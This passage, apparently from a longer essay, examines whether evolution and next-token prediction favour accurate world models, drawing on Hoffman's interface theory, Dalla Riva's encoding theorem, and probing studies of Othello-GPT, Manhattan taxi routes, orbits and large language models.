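The psychologist Donald Hoffman disputes the assumption, held by most vision scientists, that natural selection favours accurate perception. He thinks an animal's perceptions may guide its actions without resembling anything in the world. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a file appears as a small picture of a sheet of paper. The picture helps the user open the file but looks nothing like the electric charges that store it.

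Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, tested the usual assumption with a game. In its simplest version, two animals choose in turn among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" animal sees the exact amounts and takes the best territory available. A "simple" animal sees only green for amounts above a threshold and red for the rest, and takes a green territory at random if there is one. The "truth" animal uses more energy to see the exact amounts and takes longer, so the "simple" animal chooses first.

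By the paper's formulas, the best threshold is about 58, which gives "simple" an average of about 70 units. An animal that saw everything and also chose first would average 75.5, so exact perception adds less than six units in this game. "Truth" has to choose second and averages only about 55, even before subtracting the extra energy it uses. It loses here because gathering more information delays its choice and uses energy.

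A later theorem doesn't rely on such costs. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues circulated a draft in 2017 and published the final version in 2021 as *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. Both animals in this game receive the same sense data. The truth animal works out the most probable state of each territory and chooses as if that state were certain. The fitness animal weights the payoff in every possible state by that state's probability and picks the territory with the highest average.

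Suppose one territory has a 60 percent chance of holding the right amount of water, worth 10 units of fitness, and a 40 percent chance of flooding, which would reduce fitness by 20. A second territory is certain to yield 4. The truth animal picks the first territory because its most probable state is worth 10. The fitness animal calculates the first territory's expected fitness as 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and picks the second.

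The truth animal loses because it ignores its own uncertainty, not because it represents the world. The fitness animal's calculation uses more information about the world, since it includes the probability of every state. So the theorem is good evidence against acting on a best guess as if it were certain, but much weaker evidence against accurate internal models. Hoffman's defenders can answer that a real animal needn't calculate any of this, because evolution could build in a response to each sensation. That seems right for some animals, depending on how many different things they have to do.

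### When short cuts are enough

Worden (2024), in *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation*, derives the fittest possible way to choose an action. Given sense data $d$, the animal should take the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$f(d,a)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(d\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s,s')$$

Here $s$ is the present state of the world, $s'$ is a state that might follow, and $v$ is the change in the animal's expected fitness. A brain can't calculate the formula in full because it would take far too much computation, but the animal only has to act as if it had done so. If it receives a single number from its senses and has only two possible actions, it can choose perfectly by comparing the number with a few fixed thresholds, without representing the world.

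Such shortcuts fail when many complicated actions depend on the same facts. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that any animal that moves skilfully faces this situation. Grasping a branch, dodging a predator and landing on a flower all depend on where things are, and a distortion that helped with one would usually make the others harder. He concludes that perception tuned to fitness outcompetes accurate perception only in games like Hoffman's, where the animal just has to pick a territory.

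Worden thinks language models rely on short cuts. In a footnote, he writes that they have no accurate model of the world, and he cites research on models that pass tests by using superficial features of the prompt. But by his own criterion, predicting a large corpus looks more like controlling limbs than picking a territory, because a single fact can affect the wording of thousands of passages.

The philosopher Manolo Martínez made a related objection in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), arguing that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for animals that respond to single cues. Suppose red berries are safe in summer and poisonous in autumn, while white berries are poisonous in summer and safe in autumn. An animal can't tell whether to eat a berry from its colour or the season alone. It has to register both facts and combine them, and neither fact is about usefulness.

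### Many goals and one perceptual system

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) starts with the example of a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. If the frog can perceive only a few categories of water, it does best to perceive "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs", which puts fresh water and very salty water in the same category. This is Hoffman's point, and it is correct for a frog that uses the water only for laying eggs.

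But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. A frog that can't tell fresh water from very salty water will go hungry. It could in principle see the pool one way when hungry and another way when about to lay eggs, but perception mostly doesn't work like that. A stick looks much the same to someone who wants firewood as to someone who wants a weapon. A single perceptual system therefore has to serve every goal, and it can ignore fewer differences as the number of goals grows.

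In 2012, Hoffman and a colleague wrote that they saw no principled reason why more goals should lead to accurate perception, but they left the question open until somebody modelled it. Berke and colleagues modelled it with simulated evolution. As the number of independent goals increased, the difference between perception tuned to fitness and accurate perception disappeared, although selection still acted only on fitness.

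*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a much smaller model. It considers a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and lists all 15 ways of sorting them into categories. If the task is to name the left-hand digit, sorting the states into {00, 01} and {10, 11} keeps one bit of information and allows a perfect score. Merging 00 with 10 and keeping the other two states separate retains 1.5 bits on average but scores only 75 percent, because 00 and 10 need different answers.

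A scheme with less information can do better than one with more, but only if it keeps the information the task needs. Adding distinctions to a scheme without removing any never lowers its best possible score, as long as the extra distinctions carry no penalty. The model has three tasks: naming the left digit, naming the right digit, and saying whether they differ. Four of the 15 schemes allow a perfect score on the left digit, but only the scheme that separates all four states allows a perfect score on more than one task. The result comes from an unreviewed preprint by independent researchers, but anyone can check it by hand.

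Accuracy may not need to cover everything about the world. Edelman, a psychologist who replied to Hoffman, grants that percepts need not resemble objects but argues that selection should still favour accurate perception of relations, such as which of two pools is saltier.

Selection can also favour false beliefs for a reason unrelated to the number of goals. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated 500 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The real payoffs determined who reproduced, but each agent acted on inherited beliefs about the payoffs, which could be wrong. When the benefit of cooperating was about four times what the cooperator gave up, most agents evolved to believe cooperating was in their interest, and none had a correct idea of the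 game. When the benefit was only about twice what the cooperator gave up, most evolved a roughly correct idea.

The false belief spread because it changed how agents treated their neighbours, who tended to cooperate too. Pretraining can't reward a false belief this way, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. The expected loss is lowest when the model gives each token its true probability of coming next. In this respect, prediction training promotes accuracy better than natural selection does, although the accuracy it rewards is about text.

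### The penalty for merging states

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies the argument about many goals to next-token prediction. Each context, the text before a token, takes the place of a goal. The trained weights take the place of the inflexible perceptual system because the model uses the same weights for every context.

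Suppose a text can be about any of several states of the world, such as a bridge being open or closed. An encoding sorts these states into groups, and the model treats all the states in a group alike. For each context $c$, a state $w$ gives the possible next tokens the probabilities $P_w(\cdot\mid c)$. If $L^*(p)$ is the lowest loss that any model with the encoding $p$ can reach, Dalla Riva proves that

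$$L^*(p)=H(Y\mid C,W)+\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\,\mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big]$$

The first term is the unavoidable entropy, the uncertainty about the next token $Y$ that remains for someone who knows both the context $C$ and the exact state $W$. The second term is the penalty for merging states. It sums the Jensen–Shannon divergence $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ over the groups $x$, weighted by each group's probability $\pi_x$, and averages the result over contexts. The divergence measures how much the next-token distributions of the states in a group differ.

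A model that has merged two states has to give the same probabilities for both. The best it can do is average the two states' probabilities, weighted by how common each state is. The penalty for merging them is the extra loss from using that average instead of the right probabilities for each state.

Suppose the bridge is open half the time. When someone on a travel forum asks "Can I drive across today?", the next word is "yes" with a probability of 0.9 if the bridge is open and 0.1 if it is closed, because some people answer without checking. A model that keeps the two states separate has an average loss of 0.469 bits on that word. A model that merges them has to give "yes" a probability of 0.5 in both, which raises the average loss by 0.531 bits, to 1 bit.

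The penalty is zero exactly when the encoding merges only training-equivalent states, which are states that lead to the same next-token probabilities in every context found in training. So the best possible predictor must separate any two states that lead to even slightly different probabilities in some training context, but it can merge the rest. A state can be a fact about the writer, such as a nationality or a mistaken opinion, as well as a fact about a bridge.

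The result is exact, but it relies on many assumptions and describes the lowest loss an encoding allows, not the loss that gradient descent will reach. Dalla Riva proves that enough data would lead to a suitable encoding, but only if the learner can get close to the best result in a problem much simpler than training a transformer. He calls this guarantee mainly conceptual. The amount of data it requires depends on how many encodings the learner might end up with, and twenty states can be sorted into groups in about 52 trillion ways.

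He also defines the model's encoding by its outputs, so two states are in the same group if the model gives the same probabilities for both in almost every context. By this definition, an enormous lookup table with the right probabilities would separate the states perfectly. The theorem therefore shows which differences must affect a predictor's output, but not what kind of internal state represents them.

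### Rare contexts and the cost of a distinction

The penalty of 0.531 bits applies only where the state of the bridge affects the next word. If that happens at one token in a thousand, distinguishing the two states lowers the average loss by only about 0.0005 bits per token. A model under pressure to stay simple might not represent the distinction.

Dalla Riva represents this pressure by adding a charge for complexity to the loss. If $\lambda$ is the share of the first state within a merged group, splitting the group is worthwhile only when

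$$\mathbb{E}_c[\mathrm{JS}(c)] > \beta\,h(\lambda)$$

where $\beta$ is the price of each bit of complexity and $h(\lambda)$ is the number of bits it takes to record which of the two states holds. For equally likely states, this is 1 bit. If the price is 0.001, the model should merge the states of the bridge when they matter for one token in a thousand, but separate them when they matter for two in a thousand. Post-training can therefore rescue a distinction that pretraining would discard, if it includes enough text where the distinction matters.

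Nobody knows what $\beta$ would be in a real training run, or whether gradient descent balances loss against complexity this way. Dalla Riva says his formula models simplicity pressure and does not describe gradient descent. The size of the training run could also matter a great deal. Over 15 trillion tokens, a reduction of 0.00053 bits per token comes to about 8 billion bits, while storing a rule about one bridge should take a few thousand at most. If the rule's complexity is counted only once, the total reduction in loss far outweighs it. Wurgaft and colleagues found something like this in their small transformers, where longer training favoured more memorisation.

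In one experiment, Dalla Riva varied how often the relevant contexts appeared by training a very small transformer on programs in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets, and removing the brackets from some share of the code. None of the code was labelled correct or incorrect. He then measured how much better the model predicted real code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. A model trained without brackets predicted both about equally well (a score of −0.002). The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code had its brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did.

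Prediction training can make a model sensitive to a global property of a program, whether its brackets match, without anyone scoring the model on that property. The experiment doesn't show that models discard rare distinctions, because brackets are extremely common in a tenth of a Lisp corpus. Repeating it with brackets in one program out of ten thousand would be more informative.

### New questions and states that text can't separate

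Even the best possible predictor of its training text can fail on a new question. Suppose the training text about a bridge only concerns whether people can drive across it. Predicting that text doesn't require the model to distinguish "closed for repairs" from "closed by flooding", because both lead to the same text. If a user later asks whether the cellars by the river are dry, the answer depends on why the bridge is closed, and a model that has merged the two states can only give an average.

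According to Dalla Riva, no prompt can get a model with fixed weights to separate two states that it can't already separate. This is true almost by definition, because his list of the pairs a model can separate covers every possible prompt. The theorem allows a model to merge training-equivalent states, but a finer encoding has the same loss, so a model can also keep distinctions it doesn't need. Only the added penalty for complexity favours the coarsest encoding.

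Dalla Riva tested the prediction about new contexts on small models trained on English, French and German versions of the same books. Their loss was higher on Italian and Finnish, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an undeciphered script. Separately trained models also differed more from each other on the unfamiliar languages. These results fit the theory but support it only weakly, because almost any account of language models would predict high loss on the Voynich manuscript.

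Dalla Riva calls two states linguistically equivalent when they give the same next-token probabilities in every possible context. No corpus, however large, can lead a model to distinguish such states, though a creature with other senses might. For example, nobody counted the pebbles on a certain beach at noon on 1 May 1350, and nothing that anybody has written depends on whether their number was odd or even.

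Xu and colleagues gave two explanations for the models' poor ratings of bodily movement, and the explanations differ in this way. Movements that people rarely describe are only training-equivalent, whereas movements that no description can convey are linguistically equivalent.

### Belief states

In the theorem, the encoding starts from the true state of the world. A language model receives only the earlier tokens, which often leave that state uncertain, so the best it can do is track how probable each state is. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. The term comes from engineering and doesn't imply that the system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

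Suppose a log records one answer a day about whether the bridge is open, with the same error rate as the forum, and the bridge has a one in ten chance of opening or closing between entries. Before the first entry, the probability that it is open is 0.5. A "yes" raises this to 0.9. By the next day, the bridge may have changed, so the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability that the next entry is also "yes" is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.76. A second "yes" raises the probability that the bridge is open to about 0.98.

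In general, if $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and the next token is $x$, the new probability of each state $s'$ is

$$b_{\text{new}}(s')=\frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(x,s'\mid s)}{\sum_{s,s''} b(s)\,P(x,s''\mid s)}$$

An ideal predictor needs to retain only its belief state, because two histories that lead to the same belief state lead to the same predictions for everything that follows.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small trained transformers. One of the artificial processes they used to generate tokens has three hidden states, so each belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer to predict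 the tokens without giving it the hidden states, then looked for a linear map from its internal vectors to the triangle. Mapped this way, the vectors reproduced the fractal, more clearly as training went on.

Another of their processes produces two random digits, each 0 or 1, and then a third digit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Then it starts again. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so remembering the first digit doesn't help predict the second, but it does help predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the transformer's vectors separated such cases even though the next-token predictions were the same. The information was spread over several layers, and the last layer didn't contain all of it.

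In a transformer, later positions can use the vectors computed at earlier ones, so gradient descent can shape a vector to help predict tokens further ahead. A loss that scores one token at a time can therefore lead a model to represent things that matter only for later tokens.

The result comes from trained networks, so it goes beyond a proof about ideal predictors. But the processes were tiny, and the researchers designed them, so they knew the right belief states in advance. Nobody has a list of the hidden states for natural text. Reading a belief state off the vectors also shows only that the information is there. To count as a representation in the working sense, the information must also affect the model's output. Researchers have tested for such effects in larger models by changing internal vectors.

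### What robust decisions require

Predicting what comes next differs from knowing what causes it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the things that affect its success if it keeps choosing actions well when somebody interferes with its surroundings in a wide variety of ways. The closer its choices are to the best possible, the more accurate the model has to be.

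The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's choices. The barometer, with its 20 stormy days in 100 and 20 low readings, 16 of them on stormy days, shows how this is possible. A householder brings in the laundry when the chance of a storm is above one half. Now suppose that on a fraction $q$ of days, chosen at random, a prankster pushes the needle down. A householder who knows $q$ and sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at

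$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{low})=\frac{0.2\,q+0.16\,(1-q)}{q+0.2\,(1-q)}$$

This chance falls from 0.8 when there is no prankster to 0.2 when the prankster comes every day. It passes one half at $q = 1/6$, so a good decision-maker leaves the laundry out when the prankster comes on more than one day in six. If pushing the needle down caused storms as often as they follow natural low readings, the chance would stay at 0.8 whatever $q$ was, and the householder should always bring the laundry in. An observer can therefore tell which causal model the householder's choices reflect by varying $q$ and seeing whether the householder switches.

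Richens and Everitt prove their result under conditions that pretraining doesn't obviously meet. The agent must know which intervention has taken place, its choices must not alter the facts that determine its payoff, and, most importantly, it must cope with a very wide range of interventions. Low loss on a fixed corpus doesn't guarantee this last ability, even if the text describes many interventions.

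As with Dalla Riva's encoding, an observer can recover the causal model from the agent's behaviour, but the model need not exist inside the agent as a separate causal diagram.

### The subway again

These results support part of Chalmers's inference. Suppose a story's next sentence depends on whether the traveller is at 125th Street or 59th Street. A predictor that treats the two stations alike will have a higher loss than one that distinguishes them. The best possible predictor must therefore track more than which words tend to go together. It must track the traveller's position, as far as the text gives clues to it and later text depends on it.

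Dalla Riva's theorem is harder to apply to the subway's layout than to the traveller's position. The position changes from story to story, so it is the sort of state that an encoding can separate or merge. The A train's route is the same in nearly every story, so in the theorem it belongs to the rule that turns a state and a context into probabilities, which the theorem assumes is already optimal. A perfect predictor must give the right next stop in every context, but the theorem doesn't show how it stores that knowledge.

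The New York subway has 472 stations, which makes about 222,000 ordered pairs of start and destination. A table with a route for every pair would answer the same questions about routes as a map. Dalla Riva's measure of complexity gives the map and the table the same score, because it depends only on how finely the encoding divides the states, and both divide them identically. Edelman's truth about relations doesn't distinguish them either, since the table contains the same relations, one pair at a time.

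The reason to expect a map has to be that it takes less storage. It needs only the stations and the links between neighbouring ones, and it can also help with travel times, closures and the quickest way to the airport, each of which would otherwise need its own table. A model with limited weights should therefore do better with something like a map, for the same reason that Worden thinks an animal that uses spatial information in many ways needs a model of space. The transformers that learned to work out a new shop's prices from its receipts suggest that training can find a general method when there are too many cases to memorise. This makes Chalmers's conclusion quite plausible, but the argument depends on storage limits and on what gradient descent tends to find, and the conclusion does not follow from the theorem.

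If this argument is right, models trained on real text should have world models of uneven quality. Thousands of stories mention Times Square, so getting it wrong would raise a model's loss a lot. Far fewer mention Beach 105th Street, a quiet subway stop on the Rockaway peninsula in Queens, so confusing it with Beach 98th Street would hardly raise the loss.

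## What has been found inside models trained to predict

If limited storage favours maps over tables, a model trained on enough text about a city should end up with something like a map of it. Experiments testing whether trained networks do this have so far had mixed results. Some networks form an accurate representation of the situation that produced their data and use it, while others predict almost perfectly with a representation that is largely incoherent.

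Under a common working definition, a network represents a fact if its internal vectors carry information about that fact and the information affects the network's behaviour. Researchers test these two conditions separately. To test the first, they train a probe, a small program that predicts the fact from the vectors, such as who holds a square on a game board. A powerful probe can be misleading because it may compute the fact from whatever else the vectors contain, so researchers often compare its accuracy with that of the same probe on a network with random weights. To test the second, they change the vectors until the probe's prediction changes, then check whether the network's output changes to match. Both tests should also work in situations unlike the training data, where memorised cases don't help.

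### The board inside Othello-GPT

Chalmers's main evidence for world models came from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's color. One move can flip several discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

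In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, and each square was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. They also trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was only 0.02 percent, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

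Their best probe misread 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26.2 percent when it read the same layer of a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its vectors until the probe reported a change in one square, for example from white to black. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the alteration and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is especially strong evidence, because the network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from any game it trained on.

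The weak point was the probe. It was itself a small neural network, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, it might have computed the board instead of finding it in the model. Linear probes, which do little more than take a weighted sum, misread over 20 percent of squares. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it codes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" are over 99 percent accurate from the middle layers onward. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared such a probe with a tougher baseline, the score from ignoring every flip. The probe closed 92 percent of the gap between that score and a perfect one.

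According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can read the board even from a single-layer network, but only deeper networks use the board to predict moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

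The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the view that large language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but limits the conclusion to the game. This seems right. Othello-GPT had no post-training, so everything it learned came from prediction. But Othello has only 64 squares and a few simple rules, and 20 million random games cover it far more thoroughly than any corpus covers the real world.

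### Many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to work out the state of the board by adding up a great many narrow rules, whereas a person who knows Othello applies the same rule for flipping discs everywhere on the board. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues found a neuron that roughly follows one such narrow rule. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just moved on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The rule covers only one line of squares and ignores who held B4 and C4 before, so it must sometimes be wrong.

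Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activity with a flowchart of up to four questions about the board. This worked fairly well ($R^2$ above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then switched off the neurons that responded to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 a legal move. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell to under 1 percent of its former value in 7.7 percent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8 percent of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. So the neurons do roughly what the flowcharts suggest, but the network must have other ways to reach the same answer, since the probability usually did not fall that far.

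These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because the network can use local rules to work out the board. But a network with separate rules for separate places, like the gradient-trained one that computed the two halves of a skull separately, is more likely to fail where it has had less training. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58, though this could have other causes.

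### Maps, dates and rhymes in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied locations and dates because these are facts that can be checked. They gave base versions of Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion weights, the names of places, people and works, and took the vector for the last token of each name. A linear probe could estimate latitude and longitude, or a date, from these vectors. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports similar maps of major cities in two other language models.

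*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examined the smallest Llama 2 model using 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places on the US mainland. It used half of each set to fit the probe and the other half to test it. In one of the middle layers, the release dates lay along a curve similar to the one on which Claude 3.5 Haiku stores character counts.

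Gurnee and Tegmark found the maps in base models, so post-training did not produce them. The maps are better evidence that the models contain the information than that they use it. People mention Lyon and Grenoble in similar contexts because the cities are close together, so a model might give them similar vectors without ever using their positions to answer a question.

The evidence that a model uses what it represents internally is better for rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features (patterns of internal activity that go with a particular idea or word) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit"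 feature, the new line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

So a model that outputs one token at a time can choose the end of a line first and build the rest of the line towards it. Prediction training rewards this because the early words of a line of verse depend on the rhyme the poet planned. Claude 3.5 Haiku's pretraining probably included plenty of verse, so it may well have learned to plan rhymes there, but the experiment can't confirm that because the model was also post-trained.

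### A street map with flyovers

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran an experiment very close to Chalmers's subway example. They turned Manhattan taxi rides into sequences that listed the origin, the destination and then each direction in order, such as "north" or "east". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained transformers to predict the next direction, without any post-training. When the model trained on shortest routes was tested on trips it had never seen, 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible.

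Vafa and colleagues suspected that such tests are too easy, and illustrated the problem with a game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board. Yet its next move will be legal in over 99 percent of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end. Detecting that it lacks this information requires checking longer sequences of moves.

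They therefore tested the taxi models on longer continuations in two ways. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, the model should recover the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

| Routes used in training | Next direction is valid | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations from the same place | Differences between places recovered |
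|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

In the test of routes to the same place, a pair of routes scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. A model with a good map could therefore score low because of a few random errors. To check this, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just random.

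The errors mattered when a trip included detours. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen direction with the valid one to which it gave the lowest probability, as if a road were closed. When they did this at 1 percent of turns, the shortest-route model completed only 66 percent of its trips with valid directions, and at 10 percent of turns it completed only 6 percent. The random-walk model did far better and still completed about half its trips when three quarters of its turns were detours.

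Random walks also provided by far the most training data, which may explain part of the difference. But the model trained on routes with varying traffic was no better than the one trained on plain shortest routes, even though it had 14 times as many training tokens, so variety probably mattered more than quantity. This fits the experiments with shops and receipts, in which networks learned the general method only when the set of shops was varied enough.

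Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on their tests, while a version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games cover much less of what can happen. People also write for their own purposes, so in this respect a text corpus is more like championship games than random ones.

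Part of the disagreement is about what a world model is. *MetaOthello* (2026) says that interpretability researchers have converged on a modest definition, an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the current state of whatever produced the data. The shortest-route model comes close to meeting this definition, because a probe can identify the taxi's intersection 91 percent of the time. But the model doesn't use this information consistently, and understanding requires a world model that also includes how things change, as a driver would need to know to get around a road closure.

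### Ellipses without gravity

Scientists can also predict something accurately without knowing why it happens. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated planets moving around suns, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that positions became tokens, and trained the network on 20 billion of these tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

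By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already relied on this law should need only a little extra training to report the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and its estimates of the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. In one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't mention distance at all. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. When a model had the true masses, positions and velocities to work from, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

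*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure more to the design of the network and its input than to the task of prediction. As tokens, positions 3,500 and 3,501 are no more alike at the start of training than positions 1 and 7,000, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly ($R^2$ of 0.86), which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

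Liu and colleagues trained transformers directly on the coordinates. When a network could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the size and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When a network could use only the last two positions, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network with the longer history also made better predictions, so the loss favoured Kepler's description of the orbit as an ellipse over Newton's description in terms of force.

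These networks predicted numbers instead of tokens, and Liu and colleagues only probed them, while Li and colleagues also intervened on theirs. The force is also roughly proportional to the change in the planet's velocity from one step to the next. It can therefore be read almost directly from a network that holds the last two positions and its prediction of the next one, even if the network calculates nothing like gravity. But the ellipse result suggests that a network can represent something real about orbits without learning Newton's law.

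Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Othello networks new tasks. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. Such boards can lead to different games later, so a good predictor has to distinguish them eventually. But it can go back to the list of moves at every turn, and it doesn't need the whole board to predict the next move.

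This conflicts less than it seems to with the 99 percent accuracy of probes that read the board. A probe that gets each of the 64 squares right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get the entire board right only about half the time. Unlike probes, the new tasks test what a network generalises from when it learns something new, and a network may carry information about the board without generalising from it.

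### Whether models converge

Liu and colleagues' networks learned to predict the same orbits in different ways, depending on how much history they could use. Large models trained on broad data may differ less. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. Researchers can test this by giving captions to a language model and the matching photographs to an image model, then comparing which items each model represents as similar. If both represent a beagle as much more similar to a spaniel than to a bridge, their representations are alike in that respect. Huh and colleagues found that this likeness increased with the models' ability.

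In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argue that much of the increase came from how researchers measured it. Larger models have longer vectors, and some measures give longer vectors higher scores even when the two models have nothing in common. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match between a layer of one model and a layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models have more chances of a high score by luck.

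Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the data so that captions no longer matched their photographs, then measuring how high the scores got by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend mostly disappeared for measures of the overall arrangement but remained for measures of which items are nearest neighbours. Larger models agree more about whether the spaniel is among the beagle's closest neighbours, but not about how close it is. Gröger and colleagues say their version "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

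Even this weaker agreement is interesting, because an image model can't have learned its arrangement from patterns in English prose. But people chose what to photograph as well as what to write, so both models may have learned what people find noticeable. Models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

### Marks left by prediction and by evolution

If prediction shaped these models, it should affect their performance even on tasks that don't look like prediction. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same mechanical procedure decodes any message, so the content shouldn't matter. Yet GPT-4 got 51 percent of messages right when the answer was a likely sentence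 and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 seems to have relied partly on what the message was likely to be.

GPT-4 is a post-trained chatbot, so this effect of pretraining survived later training on other objectives. McCoy and colleagues then tested o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically for reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they report that o1 scored much higher on many of the tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. They note that o1's training probably still included next-word prediction.

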